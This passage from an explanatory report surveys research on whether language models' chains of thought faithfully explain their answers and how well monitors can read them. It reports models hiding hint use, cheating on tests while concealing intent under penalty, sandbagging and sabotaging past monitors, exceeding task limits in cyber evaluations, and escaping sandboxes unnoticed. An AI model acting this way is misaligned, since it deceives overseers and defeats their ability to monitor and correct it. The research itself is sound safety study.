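A chain of thought differs from those human explanations in several ways. The human explanations came after the action, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep an objective out of its text, and Barez and colleagues note that people do not normally undergo anything comparable. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's activations in ways that would be neither possible nor acceptable with a person. Barez and colleagues therefore think it reasonable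 to hold written reasoning to a higher standard than human self-report when people use that reasoning as an explanation.

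## Can written reasoning be trusted as an explanation of the answer?

Traced examples such as the trigonometry derivation are too few to show how often written reasoning misstates where an answer came from, so researchers have devised tests they can run on thousands of chains of thought. These tests require a standard for what counts as a good explanation. Barez and colleagues propose four conditions and illustrate them with a geometry problem.

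### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

A user asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to reach 30 cm. This looks like a full explanation, but it could fail in several ways:

| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle chain could fail |
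|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Someone changes the 13 to 16, and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the written reasoning and not from something else | The prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", which the model copies, and it answers 32 |
| Completeness | The text includes every factor that mattered to the answer | The model remembered the answer for this triangle and doesn't say so |
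| Soundness | The steps follow the rules of correct reasoning | The model writes that the square root of 169 is 16 |

One fault can violate several of the four conditions. A model that copies the false sum also leaves out the real reason for its answer and writes bad arithmetic. A chain can also meet one condition and fail another. This matters for the tests below because each test checks only one or two conditions.

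Soundness is the least convincing of the conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. An accurate account of a model's faulty reasoning still explains its answer.

No test can compare a written chain of thought directly with the model's true reasoning, because nobody has a complete record of that reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies.

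### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known test mainly checks whether the written reasoning is complete. Researchers add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then look for any mention of it in the chain of thought.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. They reordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern, and they wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this design as roughly holding the written reasoning constant while varying the bias. If the answer then changes, something besides that reasoning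 must have affected it.

Two years later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. Their hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, a fake answer key and a piece of grading code that revealed the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Anthropic later wrote in reports on its newer models that such tests no longer worked because the models rarely followed hints. Redwood Research checked this by rerunning the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong.

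All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a model that follows a correct hint can also give a valid argument for the answer, which makes it unclear whether it used the hint. Some models might also have found the right answer on a second try without any hint. When the researchers adjusted for each problem separately, the gap shrank to about 20 points but did not disappear for any model.

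The most recent GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show users only a summary of the chain of thought. The summary could have omitted a hint that the model mentioned in the original text, so these scores are not comparable with scores for models whose full chains are public.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which model judges the transcripts. In its replication, Redwood Research used another language model to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3 Opus's figure was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published, but nobody knows which judge was right. Redwood also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less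 often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and could not explain why. An automated system ran most of the experiments, and the person who wrote them up estimated around an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate. There is strong evidence that models often fail to mention hints, but an exact percentage for any one model means little.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any account of a parallel computation in ordinary language has to leave things out, so failing to mention the hint doesn't show that the rest of the text is false.

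The researchers first repeated the hint test on three small models from Meta and Google, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the chains were unfaithful by that test's standard in every setting. They then applied two other tests to those chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checked whether its answer changed when it had to respond without a chain.

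Many of the chains that had failed the hint test passed these tests. In many settings, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the testable chains contained a step whose removal from the model's memory changed the model's answer.

Both tests show that the text, or the knowledge it expresses, often affected the answer. The hint test measures completeness, meaning whether the text includes everything that affected the answer. A chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit other influences, so these results are not evidence that the hint test was wrong about what it measured.

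Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was a fake answer key or black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning all along, but the model didn't always have room to mention it.

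This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model mentions the hint in a share *q* of its chains, the chance of at least one mention in *k* chains is roughly

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

For *q* = 10% and *k* = 16, this comes to about 81%. A model that leaves out the hint nine times in ten would therefore score well, though someone reading a single chain would usually learn nothing about the hint. The flat results for the other hints may just mean that *q* was close to zero.

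Their most informative experiment swaps chains between prompts. Suppose a model writes one chain without the hint and another with it, and the second chain never mentions the hint. Let *p*(prompt, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular prompt and chain. Then

direct effect = *p*(with hint, first chain) − *p*(without hint, first chain)

indirect effect = *p*(without hint, second chain) − *p*(without hint, first chain)

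The indirect effect measures how far the second chain pushes the model towards the hinted answer when the hint is absent. For the professor hint, it was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the fake answer key, but smaller for the black squares. Larger models mostly showed indirect effects too, but for Qwen3-32B with the fake answer key the effect was negative, meaning its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

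The chains therefore had some influence on the model's answers, but they could still be poor explanations. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option A, the argument may help produce answer A while the reader never learns about the professor's opinion. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk.

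### Cutting, changing and shuffling the text

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced several edits to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They replaced the chain of thought with dots, cut it short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the written steps had apparently made little difference. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) cites this work as evidence that models often ignore logical errors in their own reasoning.

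Editing a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changes gives results that are hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it by a second route, as with the Hydra effect. If the answer changes, the edit may have confused the model. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain with a deleted or paraphrased step may be text the model would never write itself, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons. They consider telling these explanations apart an open problem.

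Wang and Wei applied a more systematic set of edits to recent open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One model wrote a chain, and the same model or another one then had to answer with the finished chain in its prompt. These are the results for one of the eight pairings of models, over 1,500 questions:

| What the answering model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 49.9% |
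| The chain with all its words in random order | 69.6% |
| The chain cut into three-word pieces in random order | 78.3% |
| The chain with its sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| The original chain | 84.2% |

Completely jumbling the words left more than half of the benefit, and shuffling whole sentences reduced it by less than one percentage point. Removing statements such as "the answer is C" made little or no difference, so the models were not simply copying a final answer. Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no benefit.

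If a model can answer almost as well with the sentences in any order, it is not following the argument from beginning to end when it reads the finished chain. The order may still have mattered when the chain was written, because each sentence could build on the ones before it. Most of the questions came from multiple-choice exams, where a few relevant facts may be enough. The pattern largely held on open-ended mathematics, though the models sometimes needed longer pieces of the chain kept intact. On the rearrangement task that He and colleagues studied, however, small models did no better than guessing when random tokens replaced their chains.

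Some chains already contain a mistake, so no edit is necessary. Arcuschin and colleagues documented cases of silent correction, in which a model makes an error and later continues as if it hadn't. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle problem. A model might calculate the third side as 16 cm, then write that it will add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and arrive at the correct perimeter of 30 cm. Following the written steps literally would give 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from some other computation.

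Arcuschin and colleagues also found chains of thought for difficult university-level competition problems in which the model made a nonsensical leap and still reached the right solution. The prompts contained no planted hints, so these cases suggest that unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests.

Barez and colleagues treat some of these failures as more serious than others. They consider a chain that hides a bias actively misleading, because it describes a decision process that did not take place. A chain with a silently corrected error is still partly useful, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model. An omitted shortcut is harder to find, since the text may be coherent without it. They regard such a chain as incomplete rather than false, and say it can be useful if other methods confirm it.

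### When the model cannot answer without the text

The hints in these tests were very easy to use. A model can read "the answer is A" and choose A in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. The necessity argument applies only to hints that the model has to work through in writing, so it doesn't predict that these hints will appear in the text.

In August 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, and described the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It then added a clue, so if the model got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

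METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how likely each model was to work out each clue's answer without writing anything. It counted a clue as trivial for a model if the likelihood was 99% or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three types of hint METR copied from earlier Anthropic tests were trivial for every model.

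Among 21,272 responses in which the model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful, and those may have been labelling errors. But METR counted a response as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Models often failed a stricter standard that required them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complex.

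METR illustrates the difference with a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that it had a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, get 16, wonder what 16 plus 7 is, and answer 23. This chain contains all the arithmetic, so it passes the looser test, but it gives a false source for the numbers. The need to write makes the model show its working, but doesn't make it honest about where the numbers came from.

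The experiment has limits. Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them. METR was concerned that the prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often. It also excluded clues that models could not reliably solve and most cases in which models chose freely whether to use a clue.

For many safety purposes, it may be enough that a reader can tell what the model is doing. A separate model that saw the chain but not the clue could nearly always tell whether the clue had been used, even when the chain was unfaithful by the strict standard. Emmons and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitoring when a task requires a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can be part of the computation on hard tasks, and suggest judging faithfulness task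 by task.

### Numbers on a whiteboard

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a chain of reasoning can be essential to an answer and still explain it badly. It compares a model to a person who has to solve a problem in a room with a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down results they will need later but leave out most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use private abbreviations.

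Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning tokens are best understood as state, which in computing means the information a process needs to continue, and not as a description of the reasoning. The model also keeps keys and values from earlier positions, but it could recompute all of these from the same text. The text therefore determines what happens next, apart from the random choice of tokens, but it doesn't show what the model computed from it.

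Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to get each new number is to multiply the earlier ones in pairs, working inwards from the two ends of the list, and add up the products:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

Suppose a program uses this rule and writes down only the numbers. It needs all five earlier numbers to calculate 42, and if someone changed the 14 to 15, it would get 44. The list therefore meets the condition of causal relevance, but it doesn't show the multiplications or the rule. A different program could have used a shortcut formula, multiplying 14 by 3 to get 42, and written the same list.

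The numbers could also be encoded. A program might add 10 to each number before writing it, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 when it reads the list back. The program would work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

The example shows that a text can be necessary without explaining anything. It doesn't show that language models use private codes, and METR's results suggest that the models it tested mostly did not, since readers could follow how the models worked out the clues. Levy and colleagues' evidence shows that reasoning tokens are not reliably a faithful explanation, but they go too far when they state without qualification that the tokens are not one.

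How well a list of results explains an answer also depends on what the reader wants to know. The list and the rule for Catalan numbers are enough to check that 42 is correct, but the list doesn't show which method the program used. The triangle chain is an intermediate case because it contains the formula as well as the results.

Levy and colleagues suspect that a model's two uses of the text may conflict, because it has to use the same tokens to carry on its computation and to describe it. The text that best supports the computation might be repetitive or unreadable, while a clear narrative might leave out information the model needs. We don't yet know how severe this conflict is in practice.

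### How many researchers rely on it

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers about chain of thought to find out how widely researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. They collected the most recent papers on the preprint site arXiv that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. These papers dated from April 2024 to June 2025. They then used GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on extracts, into five levels, from making no claim about explanation to relying on the chain of thought for safety.

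They concluded that 217 papers, or 21.7%, depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Of these, 186 used it as part of a method, for instance to diagnose a model's errors, and 31 used it to support a claim about safety. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can be dangerous:

| Field | Papers that relied on the chain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 of 35 | 40% |
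| Autonomous robots and vehicles | 14 of 37 | 38% |
| Law and finance | 3 of 13 | 23% |

The headline figure may be too high. When Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they disagreed with it about ten papers that it had put in the top two levels. At a rate of 21.7%, GPT-4o would put about 22 of every 100 papers in those levels, so nearly half of those placements could be wrong. The annotator judged that nine of the ten papers made no claim about explanation. Most of the disagreements concerned papers that used chains in their methods, for example as a reward signal, without claiming that the chains showed how the model worked. Correcting any papers that GPT-4o had placed too low would raise the figure.

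An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), gave 244 papers out of 1,000. It put the share in autonomous systems at 63% (17 of 27 papers), compared with 38% in the newer version. Because each field has so few papers, these shares depend heavily on how the survey selects and classifies papers. Barez and colleagues say they checked the papers in the three fields by hand for the newer version, so its figures are probably more reliable.

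The survey suggests that a substantial minority of papers rely on an assumption that the tests above call into question. Their results may still be right, because a chain of thought may be accurate enough for a particular use.

### Looking for unfaithful chains from the inside

All the tests so far require planting a hint or altering the chain or the model, which makes them impractical for checking ordinary answers. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a classifier that instead looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning in a model's activations, using the Jacobian lens to read them.

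They ran each question and its chain through a model and recorded the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. For questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, they calculated the average difference in activations at each layer and at five stages of the chain. They then used the lens to find the words most closely associated with these differences. For a new chain, the classifier uses how strongly the activations match these words, where in the network they match, and how the match changes over the course of the chain.

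In faithful chains, the activations stayed associated with words about the task's context, and words about checking became more prominent later. In unfaithful chains, words about explaining and reporting dominated, and words about the context faded early. The activations also followed the visible text more closely in faithful chains, especially near the end. The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged about 74%, compared with about 65% for the best alternative method on each model. It ranged from 88% on one set of chains with planted hints to 62% on a set of biomedical questions.

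The main weakness is that most of the activations came from a model that hadn't written the reasoning. Wang and colleagues took chains written by more than ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and replayed them through Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the reader and writer were different models, the activations can't contain the computation that originally produced the answer. The classifier may have learned what unfaithful reasoning looks like to a reader, which could be useful but doesn't compare a model's words with its own computation.

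The labels have a similar limitation, because a classifier trained on them learns to reproduce the judgements behind them. In four of the five datasets, human experts had decided which chains were faithful, and in the fifth the label depended on whether the chain acknowledged a planted hint. The language models that Wang and colleagues used as competing judges had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better by reading the text alone.

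Barez and colleagues propose comparing the chain directly with activations in the model that wrote it. They would match each written step to activations, change those activations, and check whether the later steps and the answer change too. If a chain passed this test, every step in it would have contributed to the answer, though the chain might still leave out other causes. The most detailed methods for doing this are too resource-intensive to use routinely on large models, and most of them analyse one token at a time, while a reasoning step usually spans many.

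## What can a monitor learn by reading the chain of thought?

A monitor checks for one property at a time, such as whether a model cheated. The chain of thought helps if it contains evidence of that property, even if it doesn't fully explain what the model did. Most such monitors are themselves language models that read another model's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, and the repair counts as finished when the automatic tests pass. The agent writes, "The tests only look at the final number, so I can return 42 without fixing anything," and then does so. It hasn't explained how it noticed the weakness in the tests or what else influenced it, so the chain fails the condition of completeness. But that sentence is enough for a monitor to stop the agent. Conversely, a chain that accurately described almost all of a long task but left out the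 theft of a password would be useless to a monitor looking for theft.

Researchers therefore measure monitorability separately from faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or activations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should detect. A model can be easy to monitor for one of these and hard to monitor for another.

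### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, testers have to know what the model really did, and they can't take the model's word for it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which get around this problem in three ways:

| Kind of test | How the testers know the truth | What the monitor has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change something, for instance by adding a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it | Whether the change affected the behaviour |
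| Process | Experts list the few possible routes to a solution, such as the theorems that could solve a mathematics problem | Which route the model took |
| Outcome-property | They check the output directly, for instance for code that exploits a flaw in its tests | Whether the output has that property |

The score is called g-mean². The g-mean is the geometric mean of two success rates, so its square is their product:

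g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero.

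In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score. They also added a filter for intervention tests. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a changed answer after a hint may be due to chance. The filter makes the estimates less sensitive to questions whose answers vary in this way.

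### More text, better monitoring

OpenAI found in 2025 that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the actions and final outputs. Models that wrote longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on the main exception, Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

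More capable monitors did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer before reaching a verdict. Monitors improved faster with extra reasoning when they could read the chain of thought. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, but less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it.

OpenAI also tested whether bigger models are harder to monitor. A bigger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning in its activations. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute, the computation used in the initial training on text, varied by a factor of about 100. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability.

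A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. In exchange, the developer must accept more computing time or slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The Russian business outlet Инк points out that longer chains can add noticeably to costs and delays for a company that handles millions of requests. The evidence for the trade-off is thin in places, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

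All these results come from tests, and models may write differently in tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, describes an OpenAI study that counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The rate ranged across models from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but from only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A monitor learns something when a model writes that it suspects a test, but what the model writes next may be a poor guide to what it writes in real use.

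### What training does to the words

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever led to a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, training favors a chain of thought that leads to better answers, but does not directly favor one that looks good.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught much of the cheating. The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in the text. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to, and the monitor missed it.

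Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point for text that mentions cheating, and honest work on a hard task succeeds 30% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, open cheating earns 0.5 and silent cheating earns 1. Although the developer wanted to discourage cheating, the penalty mostly discourages the model from mentioning it.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes judging a training set-up by whether the chain-of-thought text that earns a high reward also helps the model produce an output that earns a high reward. If it does, training reinforces an open and useful chain. The paper tested different pairs of rewards on two tasks, inserting a hidden weakness into a program and keeping track of a series of coin flips. Its classification predicted how monitorable the models became. Both tasks are far simpler than the training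 of a commercial model, where a developer may not know whether the two rewards conflict.

Rewarding only the answer can also lead to misleading reasoning text. In an Anthropic experiment that Exame recounts, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint. OpenAI notes that training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning, because a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in a low reward. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, but the company adds that two runs can't rule out damage at a larger scale.

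### Can a model choose what it writes?

CoT controllability is how well a model can change the form or content of its written reasoning when instructed to. A test might ask a genetics question and tell the model not to use the word "chromosome" while it thinks. A model that can't do this probably can't keep a plan out of its written reasoning either.

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities published tests of this kind for 13 or more models, and nearly all the models did badly. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake and then used it four more times. Most models followed instructions about their reasoning in less than 10% of cases, but followed similar instructions about their final answers in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases.

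Press accounts disagree about the best result. The Decoder reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on over 14,000 tasks, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports a maximum of about 15.4% on over 13,000. Both put the lowest score at 0.1%.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, though OpenAI found that this effect tapered off with size. Control fell as chains grew longer. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it by at most four percentage points.

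OpenAI reasonably took the low scores as good news for monitoring, but the test measures only whether a model can change its reasoning when asked. The model that Baker and colleagues trained changed its reasoning without being asked, because training rewarded the change. A model could therefore score close to zero on controllability and still have learned to leave certain things out of its reasoning.

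### GPT-6 Astra

The good news lasted about six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a much higher controllability score. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures from the model's system card, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains in which the model followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
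| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI had reported only 0.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that was for chains of 10,000 characters, probably more than 2,000 tokens. Because control falls with length, that figure can't be compared directly with the others.

Astra also did worse on direct tests of monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. When OpenAI compared outputs of similar length, Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most lengths, even when the monitor could see the full context. Shorter output therefore can't be the whole explanation. Astra may do more work between tokens or choose its words differently, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

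OpenAI also found that telling Astra about a monitor can lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought, only tool calls, even at the highest reasoning settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, apparently unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The necessity argument implies such a limit,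 but OpenAI's failure to find hidden reasoning doesn't prove that there is none.

Most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitors, so they show its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

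*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that key evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from monitoring Astra. If a model becomes harder to monitor, flags can fall even if its behaviour stays the same. For example, if a monitor's detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, the same 100 offences produce 40 flags instead of 80. Nothing suggests that the detection rate of OpenAI's monitors fell by exactly half, but a halving of flags is reassuring only if one knows how much that rate fell.

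Tests that judge a model by its actions avoid this problem, and one of them gave the opposite result. Financial Express reports that in AISI's simulated cybersecurity environments, Astra attacked targets outside its task and completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's reasoning was often informative in this test, because it acknowledged the limits of the task in writing and then went beyond them. The behaviour became much rarer when the testers stated those limits more explicitly.

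A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that had access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. thezvi predicts that reading the chain of thought will soon have little value where it matters most, but those tests are not enough to establish that.

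### When the text makes a monitor worse

In an AISI test, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the full chain of thought, although the 2025 results might suggest that reading it can only help. Exame reports that the monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules of a simulated security task. When it could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51%.

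Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation for the result. A plausible account of the action may have led the monitor to judge it harmless, or the record may have been so long that the monitor missed the relevant evidence. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It's therefore unclear whether another company's model would have done as badly.

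Exame mentions other published tests in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that monitors missed when they saw only the actions. One surprising comparison doesn't overturn those results or the much larger set from 2025, but it does mean developers can't assume that giving a monitor more text is safer. They have to test the monitor with and without the chain of thought, on the model it will oversee.

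### Why monitorability is falling

Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to the models becoming more intelligent and not to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. A study that he co-wrote gives a more complicated answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examines four influences through two measurements:

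| Influence | Effect that the study reports |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better can solve more without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning without a chain |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase control over the chain |
| Data generated by other models | It can also increase control over the chain |

The study measures how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each position. A model with lower perplexity has learned more of the patterns in its training text, and some of these patterns evidently let it reach in one pass a result that previously took several.

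This is the least welcome of the four findings, because the goal of pretraining is to lower perplexity. A developer can change its training data or decline to use a new architecture, but is unlikely to choose to make a model worse at predicting text. Architecture still matters, so Korbak's earlier remark can't be true of models in general, though it could still be true of Astra.

The November study's finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which such training greatly reduced control. But the November study claims only that the training *can* increase control, so the effect may depend on the tasks, the rewards or the amount of training. A developer can't predict the effect of its next training run on control from either result alone.

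The researchers call the two measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may still write out reasoning it could do silently, and it may never use its ability to alter that reasoning to deceive anyone. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no more successful at evading monitors. The researchers still conclude that the two measurements together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale towards more intelligent systems.

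### The UK institute's findings

AISI reached a similar view from its own pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

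AISI now estimates Astra's horizon without written working at about 40 minutes of a strong competition student's time, while OpenAI's system card reports 30.9 minutes. The longest horizon AISI had previously measured was about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still could not easily sustain this over tens of thousands of words, which fits the earlier finding that control declines as reasoning gets longer. AISI explicitly asked for the omission in these tests and does not report how often models do it in ordinary use.

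In a third experiment, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions and not their chain of thought. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for DERWENT, the code name of the newest model tested.

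The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. If it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

This experiment can't show what the monitor would have gained from reading the chain of thought. It is still relevant because developers who can no longer rely on it will have to rely more on monitoring actions, and doing that alone also seems to be getting harder. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

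### Two ways to lose the signal

A monitor can lose the evidence in the chain of thought if the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, or if what it writes is no longer informative. Astra shows signs of both. It has less need to write because of its 40-minute horizon, and its 60.9% controllability gives it more control over what it writes.

An older AISI test shows that evidence can be missing even when nobody asks a model to hide anything. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models in that test cheated, each over 475 runs. Models control how much they write before an action, and some wrote so little reasoning before cheating that a monitor could learn almost nothing from it. Others discussed in writing whether the action counted as cheating and then went ahead anyway, and a monitor could learn a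 lot from that discussion.

The difference matters for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its own safety cases. A case could rely on the chain of thought through an argument like this:

1. The model can't cause the harm without extended reasoning.
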